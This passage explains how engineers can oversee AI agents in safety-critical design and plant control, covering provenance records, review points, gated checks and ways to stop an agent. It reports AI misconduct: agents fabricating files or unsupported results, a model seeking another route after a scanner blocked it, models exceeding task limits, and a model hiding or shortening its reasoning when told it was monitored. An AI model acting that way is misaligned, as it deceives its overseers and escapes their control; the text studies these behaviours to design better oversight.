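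| Uncertainty | No vibration measurements; true load factor may be between 1.8 and 2.3 |
| Next action | Release the drawing for cutting; hard to reverse once the workshop starts |
| People | Requesting engineer named; reviewer's decision pending |
| Content hashes | One SHA-256 value for each stored file and source document |

The arithmetic is correct and both automatic checks pass, but the bracket is too weak. A mechanical engineer may notice the words "dry mass", because the pump will be full of liquid when it runs. If the full pump weighs 120 kg, the stress is 163.5 MPa, which is above the limit. The two masses are probably in neighbouring cells of the data sheet, so this is the kind of mistake the chip designers described. If the record had listed only "pump mass 110 kg", the mistake would have been hidden, because the source is genuine and the unit is correct.

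The uncertainty entry is useful because it gives a range for a specific engineering quantity, the load factor. A load factor between 1.8 and 2.3 puts the stress anywhere from 135 to 172 MPa even with the dry mass, so the reviewer can't tell from the calculation whether the plate is strong enough. If the AI had written only that it was 90% confident, the reviewer would not have known what to measure.

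A content hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters, and changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different value. A reviewer can therefore recompute the hash later to confirm that the file is the one the approval was based on. A matching hash doesn't show that the contents were right, and it can't reveal a substitution if somebody can replace both the file and its hash. The project should therefore keep the hashes where neither the agent nor the artefact's author can edit them.

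Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, submitted an AI-generated design for a floating wind turbine foundation to outside review. An LLM decided which steps to run, and conventional solvers did the physics calculations. The China Classification Society, which assesses marine designs, approved the design in principle, at concept level, after three rounds of questions. The system had kept its logs, the solvers' input files and SHA-256 hashes, so the team could trace each question to the computing step that produced the disputed output. The team reports that this made answering substantially faster.

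Such a record lets an auditor reconstruct what happened, but it doesn't make the AI's behaviour repeatable. For regulatory submissions, Yu and colleagues recommend repeating the whole process with different random seeds and fixing the versions of all the tools.

### The AI's account and independent evidence

Reviewers are likely to read an agent's own summary first, because it is short and clear. But the summary is only a claim about the work, written by the same model that may have made a mistake in it. Reviewers can check it against independent evidence, such as the log that the surrounding software writes whenever a tool runs, the solver's output file, or the source document. For example, the summary may state that a finite element analysis confirmed the stress when the log shows that the solver stopped with an error.

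Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking agents' summaries against the raw action logs. They cite research in which agents responded to obstacles by presenting unsupported results, substituting other sources for unavailable ones or fabricating files. An output file therefore proves little unless the reviewer knows which program wrote it. The software that runs the tools should write the log, and the agent should not have permission to change it. For the same reason, a reviewer should open a pump's data sheet from the company's document system instead of relying on a passage the agent copied.

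### How far to rely on written reasoning

Many LLMs write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps resemble the working that an engineer leaves beside a calculation, but reviewing them in the same way can be misleading. An LLM generates them as text, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that they need not match what drove its actions. For example, the steps may cite a design standard as the source of a safety factor that the model reproduced from its training data.

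In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that, according to Gizmodo, called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" means of monitoring AI agents. A year later OpenAI had evidence of that fragility in its own product. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model on 3 September, reported that Astra's monitorability (the degree to which an observer can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning) was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better able to control what appeared in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information.

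Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives figures from OpenAI's tests on more than 13,000 tasks. In some of them, OpenAI told the models to change how they wrote their reasoning. Where that reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. When testers told Astra they were monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained tool calls but no written reasoning.

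OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign that the model hid encoded reasoning in ordinary text. In OpenAI's wider evaluations, Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. The tests didn't measure how often a model misdescribes an engineering calculation it did in good faith. They do show that an instruction can change the written reasoning, so nobody should treat it as an exact record of the computation. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

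Monitoring may become even harder. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between written words. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. An engineering firm that bases its review process on readable reasoning could lose that evidence when the supplier replaces the model.

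Written reasoning is still worth keeping because it can show engineers what to check. In simulated cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Financial Express also describes, Astra's reasoning often mentioned the limits of the task before Astra went beyond them, which an alert reader could have taken as a warning. Similarly, if the reasoning for the bracket mentions a rigid wall fixing, the engineer can check the wall, though she learns very little if it mentions no doubtful assumption.

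An engineer can also test what influences the output. She might change the pump mass in the data sheet to an obviously different value and run the task again. If the calculation still uses 110 kg, the model didn't take the figure from that document, even if its stated reasoning cites it. Because LLM output varies between runs, she should run both versions several times before drawing a conclusion. This takes too long to do for every input but is practical for the few on which the result depends.

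### When explanations make people accept wrong advice

Even a clear explanation can lead a reviewer to the wrong decision. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. This is a serious problem for safety reviewers, whose main task is to find wrong answers.

Research on generative AI gives reason to expect the same problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. In another study they cite, experienced developers supervising coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan. In these cases, people seem to have relied on apparent evidence instead of checking. A display that puts a reference beside every number could have the same effect if nobody opens the references.

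Bansal's result seems to conflict with the vehicle-planning experiments, in which fuller displays helped people both accept good advice and reject bad advice. The tasks differed, but the kind of information displayed may also explain the conflicting results. In an example from the review of the transparency model, an agent plans around three constraints, one of which the operator knows is unimportant. When the display lists the constraints, she can tell the agent to ignore that one. The display helps her because she can compare it with something she knows independently.

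This suggests showing engineers the facts and assumptions on which a result depends, and leaving out the AI's arguments for accepting it. For example, a mechanical engineer can check "Pump mass 110 kg, dry" against her own knowledge, whereas "The bracket has been sized conservatively in line with good practice" only encourages her to agree. No experiment has compared these two kinds of text in a safety-critical engineering review, so a project should test its own display on artefacts with known errors.

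### Choosing the amount of detail

Showing engineers everything the AI did is unworkable. One careful reading of a 40,000-word agent log, at 250 words a minute, takes two hours and forty minutes. Mitchell and colleagues add that the relevant details are scattered across components that can change or disappear, and that even a simple question, such as why the agent chose a particular tool, may have no practical answer. But a display with only the result and an "approve" button gives the engineer nothing to judge the result by.

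A little extra detail can also do harm. The 2018 review describes two experiments in which participants guided a convoy with help from an agent called RoboLeader, which recommended route changes. Some participants received only the recommendation, others also received a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third group received the reason and the age of the information, such as one hour. In the first experiment, where participants knew little about the alternative route, the reason improved their choices and made them less complacent without adding to their perceived workload. Adding the age of the information removed the benefit, leaving results similar to those with no reason.

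The researchers suspected that participants found a report's age hard to interpret, since fog reported an hour ago might have cleared or thickened. In the second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, the reasons helped little and appeared to harm the performance of people prone to complacency. The right amount of detail therefore depends on what the reviewer already knows and whether she can tell what a detail implies for her decision.

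A layered display offers a way out. The top layer holds what the engineer needs for her decision, and every item on it opens the evidence underneath. For the pump bracket, it might read:

- Stress is 149.9 MPa, which is 96% of the limit.
- The plate fails the check if the pump's mass exceeds 115 kg. The calculation used 110 kg, dry.
- The plate is 2 mm thinner than in the last version.
- Nobody has checked the calculation independently.
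- Approval releases the drawing for cutting.

The second line is the most valuable, and ordinary software can produce it by increasing each input until the result crosses the limit. It shows engineers which number most needs checking, and one who knows that the full pump weighs 120 kg will see the problem immediately. The middle layer, one click down, would hold the inputs, sources, assumptions and tool calls from the provenance record. The bottom layer would hold the complete files, including the text sent to the model, for an investigation or audit.

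Fixed rules should determine what appears on top, because an LLM choosing the contents could leave out an important item. The top should always show failed and missing checks, any change the engineer didn't request, and any input that could by itself push the result past a limit. The same rules can feed the gates, so that the display and the automatic decision use the same record.

When the system is running, the top layer has to show less. An operator with thirty seconds to act needs to see the proposed action, its predicted effect and the time left. The reasons can stay one layer down until the plant is stable. Chen and colleagues suggest having software calculate the chance of success so the operator doesn't have to work it out under pressure.

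Reviewers may stop opening the lower layers, particularly when approval fatigue leads them to confirm one request after another without much attention. The project team can look at what reviewers open before they reject an artefact. If reviewers often find the reason in the middle layer, that kind of information should move to the top. Items that never affect a decision can move down, except failed checks, which have to stay on top however rare they are.

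## Placing review points and correcting AI-made work

Even a clear display comes too late if the engineer first sees it after the foundry has cast the part. Safety-critical work therefore needs intervention points, where a person can pause, correct, reject or stop the process. A review point is an intervention point where the process waits for that person's decision.

### Where the process should wait

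An artefact should pass review before other work depends on it. In the bracket example, the stress, plate thickness, drawing and report all depend on the pump's mass. An engineer who corrects the mass at the start changes one entry, but if she finds the mistake in the finished report, she has to redo all of that work. She is also less likely to find it there, because a number that appears in four consistent documents looks confirmed.

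The process should pause for another review before any irreversible action, even if every artefact has already passed. A drawing can be approved because the part is acceptable on paper, but releasing it for cutting also depends on whether the plate in the workshop matches the material certificate and whether anybody has changed a requirement since the approval.

A review point also belongs wherever a check returns no clear verdict. A solver may run out of time, an input may be missing, or a result may still be changing when the calculation ends. Software limited to "pass" and "fail" has to record these cases as one or the other. Macedo recommends that unattended coding agents finish in a named state, such as success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or out of budget, and that an error never count as success. In Macedo's sample, 37 of the 50 specifications named their end states. In safety-critical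 work, "no clear verdict" should be a named state, and the software should then send the artefact and the reason to a particular engineer.

### Reviewing the plan, each step, a batch or the result

Between these compulsory points, a project can choose how much work to let the AI finish before an engineer looks at it.

| What the engineer reviews | What she can correct cheaply | What she may miss |
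|---|---|---|
| The plan | An unsuitable method or a forgotten load case | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| Each step | A wrong input, before anything uses it | Conflicts between steps, and more as her attention fades |
| A batch of related steps | Conflicts within the batch | An early error that makes the rest of the batch agree with it |
| The final result | Presentation, but little else | Any error that leaves the result plausible |

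An agent can depart from a plan after a person has approved it, so ordinary software should compare the agent's tool calls with the plan and pause the agent when they differ.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied the choice between these arrangements. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking travel and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked confirming the work only at the end. When something was wrong, participants typically read the history from the beginning to find the error, corrected it and had the agent redo what followed. But one participant would rather have done the task themselves than check every step.

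Zhou and colleagues then built a model that places checks to minimise expected total time. In a test with 48 participants, these intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them.

A simplified calculation shows why a middle course saves time. Suppose a job has n steps, each taking t minutes to run and read. The engineer stops to check after every k steps, and each stop costs another c minutes while she recalls the context. If she finds an error, the agent repeats the whole block. When each step goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, a block is free of errors with probability (1 − p)ᵏ and takes 1/(1 − p)ᵏ attempts on average. The expected time for the job is then

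T = n × (t + c/k) / (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a task has 24 steps, each step takes 10 minutes and has a 2% chance of error, and each check takes 20 minutes. If a check finds an error, the steps since the previous check must be redone and checked again. On average, the task takes 12.2 hours with a check after every step, 7.0 hours with a single check at the end, and 5.9 hours with a check after every eight steps. The best interval gets shorter as errors become more common.

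The formula assumes that every check finds every error, and it gives a misspelt heading the same weight as a missing bolt. Zhou and colleagues also optimised for time, in tasks where an error leads to a repeated run rather than an injury. A project should therefore set its compulsory review points according to the consequences of an error, and use timing only to decide whether to add more between them.

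### Tan's wing-spar study

Tan tested the workflow-unit method on a computer model of a spar, the main beam inside a wing. The modelled segment was tapered aluminium, 2.4 metres long, fixed at one end and loaded at the other, with three stiffeners and four holes to save weight. Tan divided the analysis into 17 units and set the rule for each before the run.

| Regime | Units |
|---|---|
| A: deterministic gate (1) | Writing the CAD program |
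| D: conventional tool (6) | Meshing; writing and checking solver input files; finite element solution; extracting results; applying the approved criteria; assembling the report's figures |
| C, adjudicate: Tan accepts or rejects an AI draft (4) | Geometry specification; suitability of the finished geometry; acceptance criteria; report text |
| C, assist: Tan decides with AI advice (6) | Adequacy of the mesh; load cases and simplifications; adequacy of the analysis; interpretation; response to unresolved criteria; review of the whole study |

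Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the CAD program from a fixed prompt, without access to the gate's code, an engineer's reference program or any later result. The gate ran the program, opened the resulting geometry file in a separate process and made 23 checks. These covered the file's units and validity, the number and type of surfaces, the position of every hole and stiffener, the areas and the overall size. Coordinates had to be accurate to within a thousandth of a millimetre. The first program passed all 23 checks, and Tan used it unchanged.

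Tan first tested the gate on 32 cases. Twenty-five had an expected decision, and the gate's decision matched it every time. The other seven were run only to record how the gate behaved. The gate rejected 15 deliberately altered versions of the reference program, including one with a hole moved by a millimetre and one with the whole geometry scaled up a thousandfold. It also rejected another altered version that printed the correct overall dimensions but had a hole in the wrong place, because it measured the geometry and ignored the dimensions the program reported.

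Tan also decided in advance what would happen after a rejection. The AI would have at most three attempts, and on the second and third it would receive only the original prompt and a list of the failed requirements. If all three failed, an engineer would write the program, which would have to pass the same gate. If that failed too, the unit would halt and the halt would be recorded. None of these steps proved necessary. The limit on attempts still matters for safety, because every check can miss some faults, and an AI with unlimited attempts has more chances to produce a faulty program that passes.

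Three later controls prevented anyone from accidentally bypassing the gate. The meshing software accepted only geometry that the gate had admitted. The solver started only after a separate program had passed all 21 input files, and the software that applied the criteria accepted only approved criteria and material data.

### Why a stress at about half the limit did not pass

A finite element solver divides a part into small elements. Engineers can rely on its answer only if it hardly changes when the elements get smaller. Tan used three meshes, with 3,218, 12,152 and 47,046 elements. Before the run, Tan set the criteria for comparing the medium and fine meshes, which allowed a change of at most 5% for stress and 1% for displacement and buckling.

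Under the heaviest load, the fine mesh gave a stress of 246.5 MPa in the flanges, the wide strips along the spar's upper and lower edges. The allowable was 469 MPa, so the ratio was 0.526, and the flanges seemed to have nearly twice the strength they needed. But the medium mesh had given only 182.6 MPa:

change = (246.5 − 182.6) / 246.5 = 25.9%

The stress was still rising as the mesh became finer, so nobody knew which stress value to use in the ratio. The software returned "not converged" for all four stress criteria and referred them to an engineer. But the buckling criteria passed, because the lowest buckling factor was 4.835 against a required 1.5 and had changed by only about 0.1%.

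Tan, the engineer in this case, recorded the verdicts before investigating further. Away from the two ends of the spar, the flange stress changed by only 0.2% between meshes, which suggested the problem was at the ends, where the model was clamped and loaded. In the stiffeners, the stress changed by 13% even with the elements nearest the flanges left out. Tan recorded the stress question as unresolved, left the design and criteria unchanged, and deferred a better model to a later version. A review can properly end this way, provided nobody downstream treats the unresolved question as a pass.

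Tan had placed one more review point at a known weakness. A more elaborate analysis, which allows for the spar's changing shape as it bends, agreed with the simple one to within the 5% limit. A person still had to judge the result, because Tan had noted beforehand that nobody had shown that the model's way of applying the load was valid for larger rotations.

Tan designed, carried out and judged the study, which was a single run. One accepted program is not enough to estimate how often the model would succeed. Tan also ran the solver analyses only once, and did not show that the operating system could have contained a harmful program.

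A company may learn more from an audit that preceded the run. Tan divided the record of an earlier execution of the same analysis, from April 2026, into 22 items. None had all the evidence that its regime required. The surviving evidence indicated that checks presented in the record as formal or statistical verification were human judgements that nobody had written down.

### Optional intervention in the AI Engineer

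The AI Engineer, which Yu and colleagues presented in August 2026, leaves much less of the process to people. It designed a floating wind turbine foundation in four phases: turning the request into a specification, optimising the structure, producing drawings and a report, and scoring the result. Experts can inspect the output between phases, change the priority of constraints or freeze part of the design, but the system doesn't wait for them. They are therefore "on the loop" during the design run, and the process depends on a person only when engineers submit the design for outside assessment.

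An automated reviewer decides when to stop searching. It scores each design out of 100 on five dimensions and accepts a design with a total of at least 85 and no single score below 60. Steel use and unit cost make up 55% of the total, fatigue life 15%, and capacity and ease of construction the rest. A high total therefore reflects economy more than safety. The main protection against structural failure is a separate requirement that the solvers find no violation of the strength, stability and fatigue limits.

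Yu and colleagues found that the foundation needed 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, 8.1% less than the 278 tonnes in a design by human engineers, and its unit cost was also 8.1% lower. They also scored 11 existing projects both with the automated reviewer and against classification-society rules, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.717. They report no results on the intervention points, so the study doesn't show whether an expert's changes between phases improve a design or make it worse.

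Yu and colleagues regard the China Classification Society's approval in principle as proof that the threshold of 85 predicts professional judgement. They submitted one design, which scored 91, and the society approved it after the team had refined it in response to the society's questions. Without a low-scoring design for comparison, this approval can't show that the threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable work. Although the design had passed every internal gate, the outside experts still had useful questions about it, first on stability, then on strength and fatigue, and then on the moorings and extreme conditions.

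The system also handles failed calculations differently from Tan's study. If a solver doesn't converge, the AI Engineer may relax the numerical tolerance or apply the load in smaller increments. Engineers do this too, and it needn't change the limit the structure has to meet. But a looser tolerance can lead the solver to accept an inaccurate answer as converged. The system should therefore log every relaxation, and an independent check should then test the result's accuracy against a fixed limit.

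### Small changes in an automotive pipeline

*Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering* (Cheng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that starts when a customer or regulator issues a new version of a requirements document. An LLM finds what has changed, proposes updates to the design model and generates new tests. When asked to do the whole comparison at once, a model missed critical changes, so Cheng and colleagues divided the work into sections and gave the model one narrow task at a time.

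The design model changes in equally small pieces. The AI proposes an update for one requirement, and ordinary software checks that the model still compiles and has no structural faults, such as two signals driving the same input. An engineer who rejects the update knows which requirement caused the problem. If a later output fails its checks, the pipeline returns to the last version that passed and reports the failure. One LLM repeatedly replaced a double colon with a full stop when writing the final file, after every intermediate check had passed. A team that reviews only the intermediate steps would miss that kind of error.

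Each update also produces regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. In a simplified emergency-braking example, a new speed range leads to tests just inside and outside its boundaries. Each test traces to the requirement change that introduced it and to the design inputs and outputs it exercises. Engineers can therefore find the tests a correction affects without reading all of them.

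Cheng and colleagues measured only the search for relevant sections. Because company documents were confidential, they compared two versions of a public automotive process standard, using a reference that engineers had revised. The combined answers of three models included 79% of the relevant older sections. After a simple text-similarity check removed doubtful matches, 87% of the remaining matches were correct, but the share of relevant sections found fell slightly. They illustrate the design updates and tests but report no error rates for them. They also mention large time savings in industrial use, without figures.

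The 79% figure matters most to a reviewer. If the pipeline misses about one relevant section in five, some changes may never reach a review point, however carefully the engineer checks the others. The project needs a separate completeness check, such as a list of every section in both documents that an engineer must mark as changed, unchanged or removed.

### Who may edit, and what must be rerun

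Correcting an artefact is riskier than rejecting it, because a one-line edit can leave many later results looking current when they no longer are.

Every edit should pass the same check as the original, whoever makes it. Tan put engineer-written CAD through the same gate as the AI's. While reviewing the AI's program, Tan found error-handling code that the study would never use, but left it in place. The protocol allowed changes only through the repair loop, and tidying the code outside that loop would have produced a program that the gate had never measured.

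A person reviewing an AI draft may revise it before accepting it, and the record should show which parts are hers. If she rewrites most of a hazard analysis, she becomes its author, and somebody else should verify it. If she has the AI make the correction, she should review every change listed in the record.

An edit invalidates every result that used the old version, whether directly or through another result. The provenance record lists each artefact's inputs, so software can follow the chain and mark the affected results as out of date, using content hashes to tell versions apart. For the wing spar, four edits would have very different effects:

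| Edit | What no longer counts | What still stands |
|---|---|---|
| Move a hole | The gate's verdict and everything after it | The load cases, if an engineer confirms that they still apply |
| Refine the mesh | Solver input files, analyses and verdicts based on the old mesh | The gate's verdict on the geometry |
| Change the allowable stress | Stress verdicts, and the report text and judgements that rely on them | The solver's results |
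| Reword the report | Acceptance of the text | All calculations |

Human decisions go out of date in the same way. An engineer's judgement that a mesh is adequate for one geometry doesn't carry over to the next. Software can return the question to her with the differences marked, but it can't renew the judgement for her. It should suspend any permission to build or load the affected item until she has answered.

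Conventional tools reduce the work of rerunning. When a rerun step gives exactly the same output as before, the steps that depend only on that output do not need to be rerun. Tan's software, for example, reproduced all 21 solver input files byte for byte. An LLM may word a report differently each time, even if nothing has changed. Engineers should therefore regenerate AI text only when its inputs have changed, and treat the new text as a draft that needs its own acceptance. If the record of dependencies is incomplete, the safe course is to rerun every step after the edit.

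### Why the criteria stay fixed

The wing spar shows how tempting it is to correct the criterion instead of the artefact. Tan's stress rule excluded a zone at the clamped end but not at the loaded end. Excluding a similar zone at the loaded end would have reduced the change in flange stress from 25.9% to 0.2%, and might even be good engineering. The stiffeners would still have failed the convergence test, but someone could have found a reason to exclude part of them too.

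If people are allowed to choose exclusions after seeing the result, they can make almost any design pass, so passing is no longer evidence about the design. Tan therefore kept the original verdict and required that any better rule be written as a new version and fixed before a new run.

Fixing the new rule before rerunning the same model gives little protection, because the solver gives the same answer to the same input. An engineer who widens the excluded zone already knows whether the design will pass. It is better to improve the model, for example by spreading the load over the end of the spar as a real joint would, because she can't know that result in advance. If the criterion is wrong, she should justify changing it from the physics or the governing standard, without relying on the result, and an engineer with no stake in the outcome should approve the change. The record should keep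 both versions of the criterion and both verdicts. The same applies when the new rule is stricter, since people may otherwise tighten criteria only for designs they dislike.

### Safety arguments

A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system will be acceptably safe in a stated use and environment. LLMs are attractive for writing safety cases because the work is long and laborious. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

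Software can check that every claim cites some evidence, that the cited document exists and that its version is current, but it can't determine whether the evidence supports the claim. An AI-drafted case for the wing spar might state that the flange stress is 53% of the allowable and cite the solver's output correctly. If the stress had not converged, the argument would be unsound even though the reference passed every automatic check.

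NASA researchers examined the use of LLMs to produce or assess assurance arguments in a March 2025 technical memorandum. In their slides on the same work, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) explain that they had noticed growing enthusiasm for the idea in certification and wanted to know whether any science supported it. They quote the FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance, which suggests that AI could generate certification documents automatically.

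Graydon and Lehman found weaknesses in tests of whether a model can replicate an argument people have already written. A close match shows that the model produces text of the right kind, but not that the argument is sound, since the human original may be flawed. A sound argument that differs from the original would also score badly.

The memorandum concluded that much remained to be demonstrated before LLMs were fit to produce or assess assurance arguments, according to a passage reproduced in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. Models have improved a great deal since March 2025, so the memorandum is poor evidence of what they can do now. Its objection to the tests still holds, because a better model can also score well by imitating the form of an argument.

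Making assurance cases easier to write may not always be desirable. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) distinguishes struggle that helps people produce a good case from struggle that gets in their way. An engineer may discover a missing test while trying to explain why a brake is safe, and she loses that chance if an AI writes the explanation for her. She can hand over tasks such as renumbering references without losing anything. Bloomfield also expects the burden of proof to shift, so that engineers, who now have to justify using AI, may one day have to justify not using it.

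For now, it is safer for engineers to write the main claims and the reasons that connect them to the evidence. The AI can then look for outdated references, contradictions and reasons to doubt a claim, and a named engineer answers each objection in writing. A bad objection wastes a few minutes, and missing a valid one leaves the safety case no worse than before, unless the engineer treats the AI's failure to find an objection as evidence that none exists.

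Review points should follow the structure of the safety argument. An engineer should judge each step from evidence to claim separately, because someone who reads fifty fluent pages at once can easily miss one weak inference. When evidence changes, engineers must again review every claim that rests on it, up to the top-level claim that the system is safe. An unresolved result, such as the spar's stress, must appear in the safety case as an open doubt. The AI may not remove that doubt while polishing the text, and only an engineer with the authority to accept the risk may close it.

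## Stopping an AI process safely

Engineers can take weeks to resolve a doubt about a wing spar that exists only as a model. In a running plant, temperatures and pressures keep changing while people think. An operator who presses "stop" needs to know beforehand which parts of the process will keep running.

### Five ways to stop

Suppose an AI agent helps run a hypothetical chemical reactor whose contents give off heat. The agent decides how far to open the cooling-water valve and how fast to feed in reactant, and an ordinary controller carries out its commands. An operator who no longer trusts the agent can do five things, any of which her colleagues may call "stopping the AI".

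| What the operator does | Effect on the agent | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses the agent | It takes no new step but keeps its task, memory and access | Commands it has already sent |
| Rejects one action | It can't carry out that command but goes on with its task | Everything else, including another attempt at the same result |
| Withdraws its access | It can no longer use its tools or obtain output from the model | Programs that it started earlier |
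| Ends its process | The agent's own program closes | Other agents that it started, and commands waiting in a queue |
| Brings the reactor to a safe state | None, unless somebody also stops the agent | The agent, which may send new commands |

Rejecting one action is enough when the agent has made an isolated mistake, but it is a weak response to an agent that keeps pursuing a forbidden result. OpenAI found that checking individual actions is no longer enough for models that work alone for hours or days. It described a model that looked for another way to get the same result after a scanner blocked its first attempt. If the reactor's agent tries a second time to cut the cooling, the operator should withdraw its access instead of rejecting the command again.

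The same alert can also stop a task in different ways, depending on the product. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when a monitor flags possible unauthorised behaviour by GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT or Codex, the task may pause and the user may be asked to review the action. Tasks that run through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, simply stop. An engineering firm that builds an agent on the API therefore has to design its own way to resume the task and its own fallback for the equipment.

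### Why the plant may still be in danger

Suppose the agent has closed the cooling valve to 20% and the operator then ends the agent's process. The valve stays at 20% because the controller holds the last command it received. The agent can do no more damage, but the reactor is still heating up.

The operator needs a safe state, a condition in which the equipment poses no unacceptable hazard. For this reactor, that means the cooling valve fully open and the feed valve shut. Switching everything off is not a safe state, since a reactor without a cooling pump may be more dangerous than one that an agent is controlling badly. Designers should specify the safe state as valve positions, speeds and temperatures, separately for start-up, normal running and cleaning. They should also state how long it stays safe, because an open cooling valve protects the reactor only while there is water to flow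 through it.

Losing the agent can itself be a fault. If the agent was adjusting the valve every few seconds to keep the temperature steady, something else has to take over immediately. A conventional controller can do this if it has been tracking the process and starts from the valve's current position. If it starts from an old setting, it may cause the disturbance that the operator was trying to prevent.

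Machines also store energy that no software command removes. The sensor manufacturer Leuze gives the example of a vertical axis without a brake, which gravity can pull down even after someone has safely shut off the compressed air. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* tells people to keep out of a machine's working area while it coasts to a stop. In the reactor, chemicals already inside keep reacting after the feed valve shuts.

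### Stop categories and the emergency stop

Machinery engineers faced this problem long before AI. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots explains to users of its robot arms in *Stop Categories*.

| Category | How the machine stops | Drive power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The stop removes power immediately, and the machine coasts or its brakes engage | Off |
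| 1 | The machine comes to rest in a controlled way, and then loses power | Off |
| 2 | The machine comes to rest in a controlled way and keeps its power | On |

A category 0 stop removes power at once. Schneider Electric calls this an uncontrolled stop because no motor slows the machine. Category 1 lets the motor brake the machine before power is removed, because cutting power at once is sometimes more dangerous. A heavy spindle, for example, may coast for minutes without power, while its motor could stop it in seconds. wenglor's *Stop Category* allows categories 0 and 1 for a shutdown in danger but reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode.

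A category 1 stop cuts power after a time delay. According to Schneider Electric's definitions, the controlled braking before the cut is not itself safety-relevant. The protection therefore has to come from the power cut, which should happen on time even if the braking fails.

ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, which summarises the 2015 edition, a single human action triggers the stop. The function is always available and overrides every other function without impairing other protective measures. The stop stays in force until somebody deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. Each stop button has a span of control, meaning the part of a machine, the whole machine or the group of machines that it stops.

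The older text from ISO (1996) also requires that the emergency stop not impair any means of releasing trapped people, which limits what the stop may override. It also covers the risk of confusing active and inactive controls, for example when somebody has unplugged a portable control panel. An operator's screen can cause the same confusion if it still shows a "stop agent" button after the connection has failed.

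ISO treats the emergency stop as a backup and forbids its use as a substitute for other safeguards. Leuze likewise ranks it below technical protection, because a person has to trigger it. A project therefore can't use an emergency stop to justify giving an agent broad control over a reactor. It should first limit what the agent can command, for example by having the controller reject any cooling flow below a set minimum.

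### Counterparts for an AI agent

Neither standard covers AI agents. The three counterparts below are an analogy with the stop categories, and no standard requires them.

In an **immediate cutoff**, ordinary software denies the agent any further tool calls or model output, whatever it is doing. This corresponds to category 0 and suits an agent that has gone outside its limits or whose next action could do harm. It may leave a job half done, for example with a feed valve open and the stirrer not yet started.

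**Finish or undo the current transaction, then cut access.** A transaction is a group of actions that is safe only if all of them happen or none does. To change from one cooling pump to another, for example, the agent must open the second line before it closes the first. If the stop arrives halfway, ordinary software completes or reverses the change, then cuts access. As in category 1, the cut has a fixed deadline. If the pumps haven't changed over within ten seconds, the agent loses access anyway and the plant's protective system deals with the result.

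**Holding the state for inspection** stops the agent from taking new steps but keeps its memory and access, so engineers can read its plan and let it resume. This corresponds to category 2 and is equally unsuitable in danger, because the agent could carry on if the pause failed. Investigators will also want the agent's state after an emergency, but the software should cut the agent's access before saving a copy.

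The analogy does not hold for energy, because a category 0 stop removes the power that moves the machine, while cutting an agent's access removes no energy from the reactor. Every agent stop therefore needs a matching instruction for the equipment, either to continue under the ordinary controller or to go to the safe state. An agent may have to lose its access at once while the reactor shuts down in a controlled sequence over several minutes.

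### Keeping the stop outside the model

An emergency stop has to work even when the agent is malfunctioning. Telling the agent to stop would work most of the time, but the message may arrive while the agent is waiting for a tool, or it may reach the main agent and none of its helpers. Models also differ in how reliably they stay within their task. In simulated tests with safeguards off, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol often went after targets outside its assigned task, whereas its successor Astra never did. If the stop works without the agent's cooperation, designers don't need to predict how a particular model would behave.

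OpenAI built such a stop for its own research computers and announced it in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code obtains a unique ID from Control Room. Any job that runs an agent also needs an approved safety case.
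2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitor has asked for a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated and the engine refuses further requests.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers keep changing the code of individual jobs, while the engines have a small number of uniform paths. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the system caches recent answers briefly to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, the engines reject every request.

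Failing this way is sensible in research, where a job that produces no output has no effect. In a plant, a computer fault could make the same design remove the agents from several reactors at once. The design is acceptable there only if each reactor already has a conventional controller or protective system ready to take over.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a job may continue after it loses authorisation, although it gets no more output from the model. This matters in control work because if an agent has already written a script that lowers the cooling flow every minute, the script can keep running without the model. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system and no count of terminations or false alerts, so the 35-second figure is the company's own.

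### The software that makes a stop recoverable

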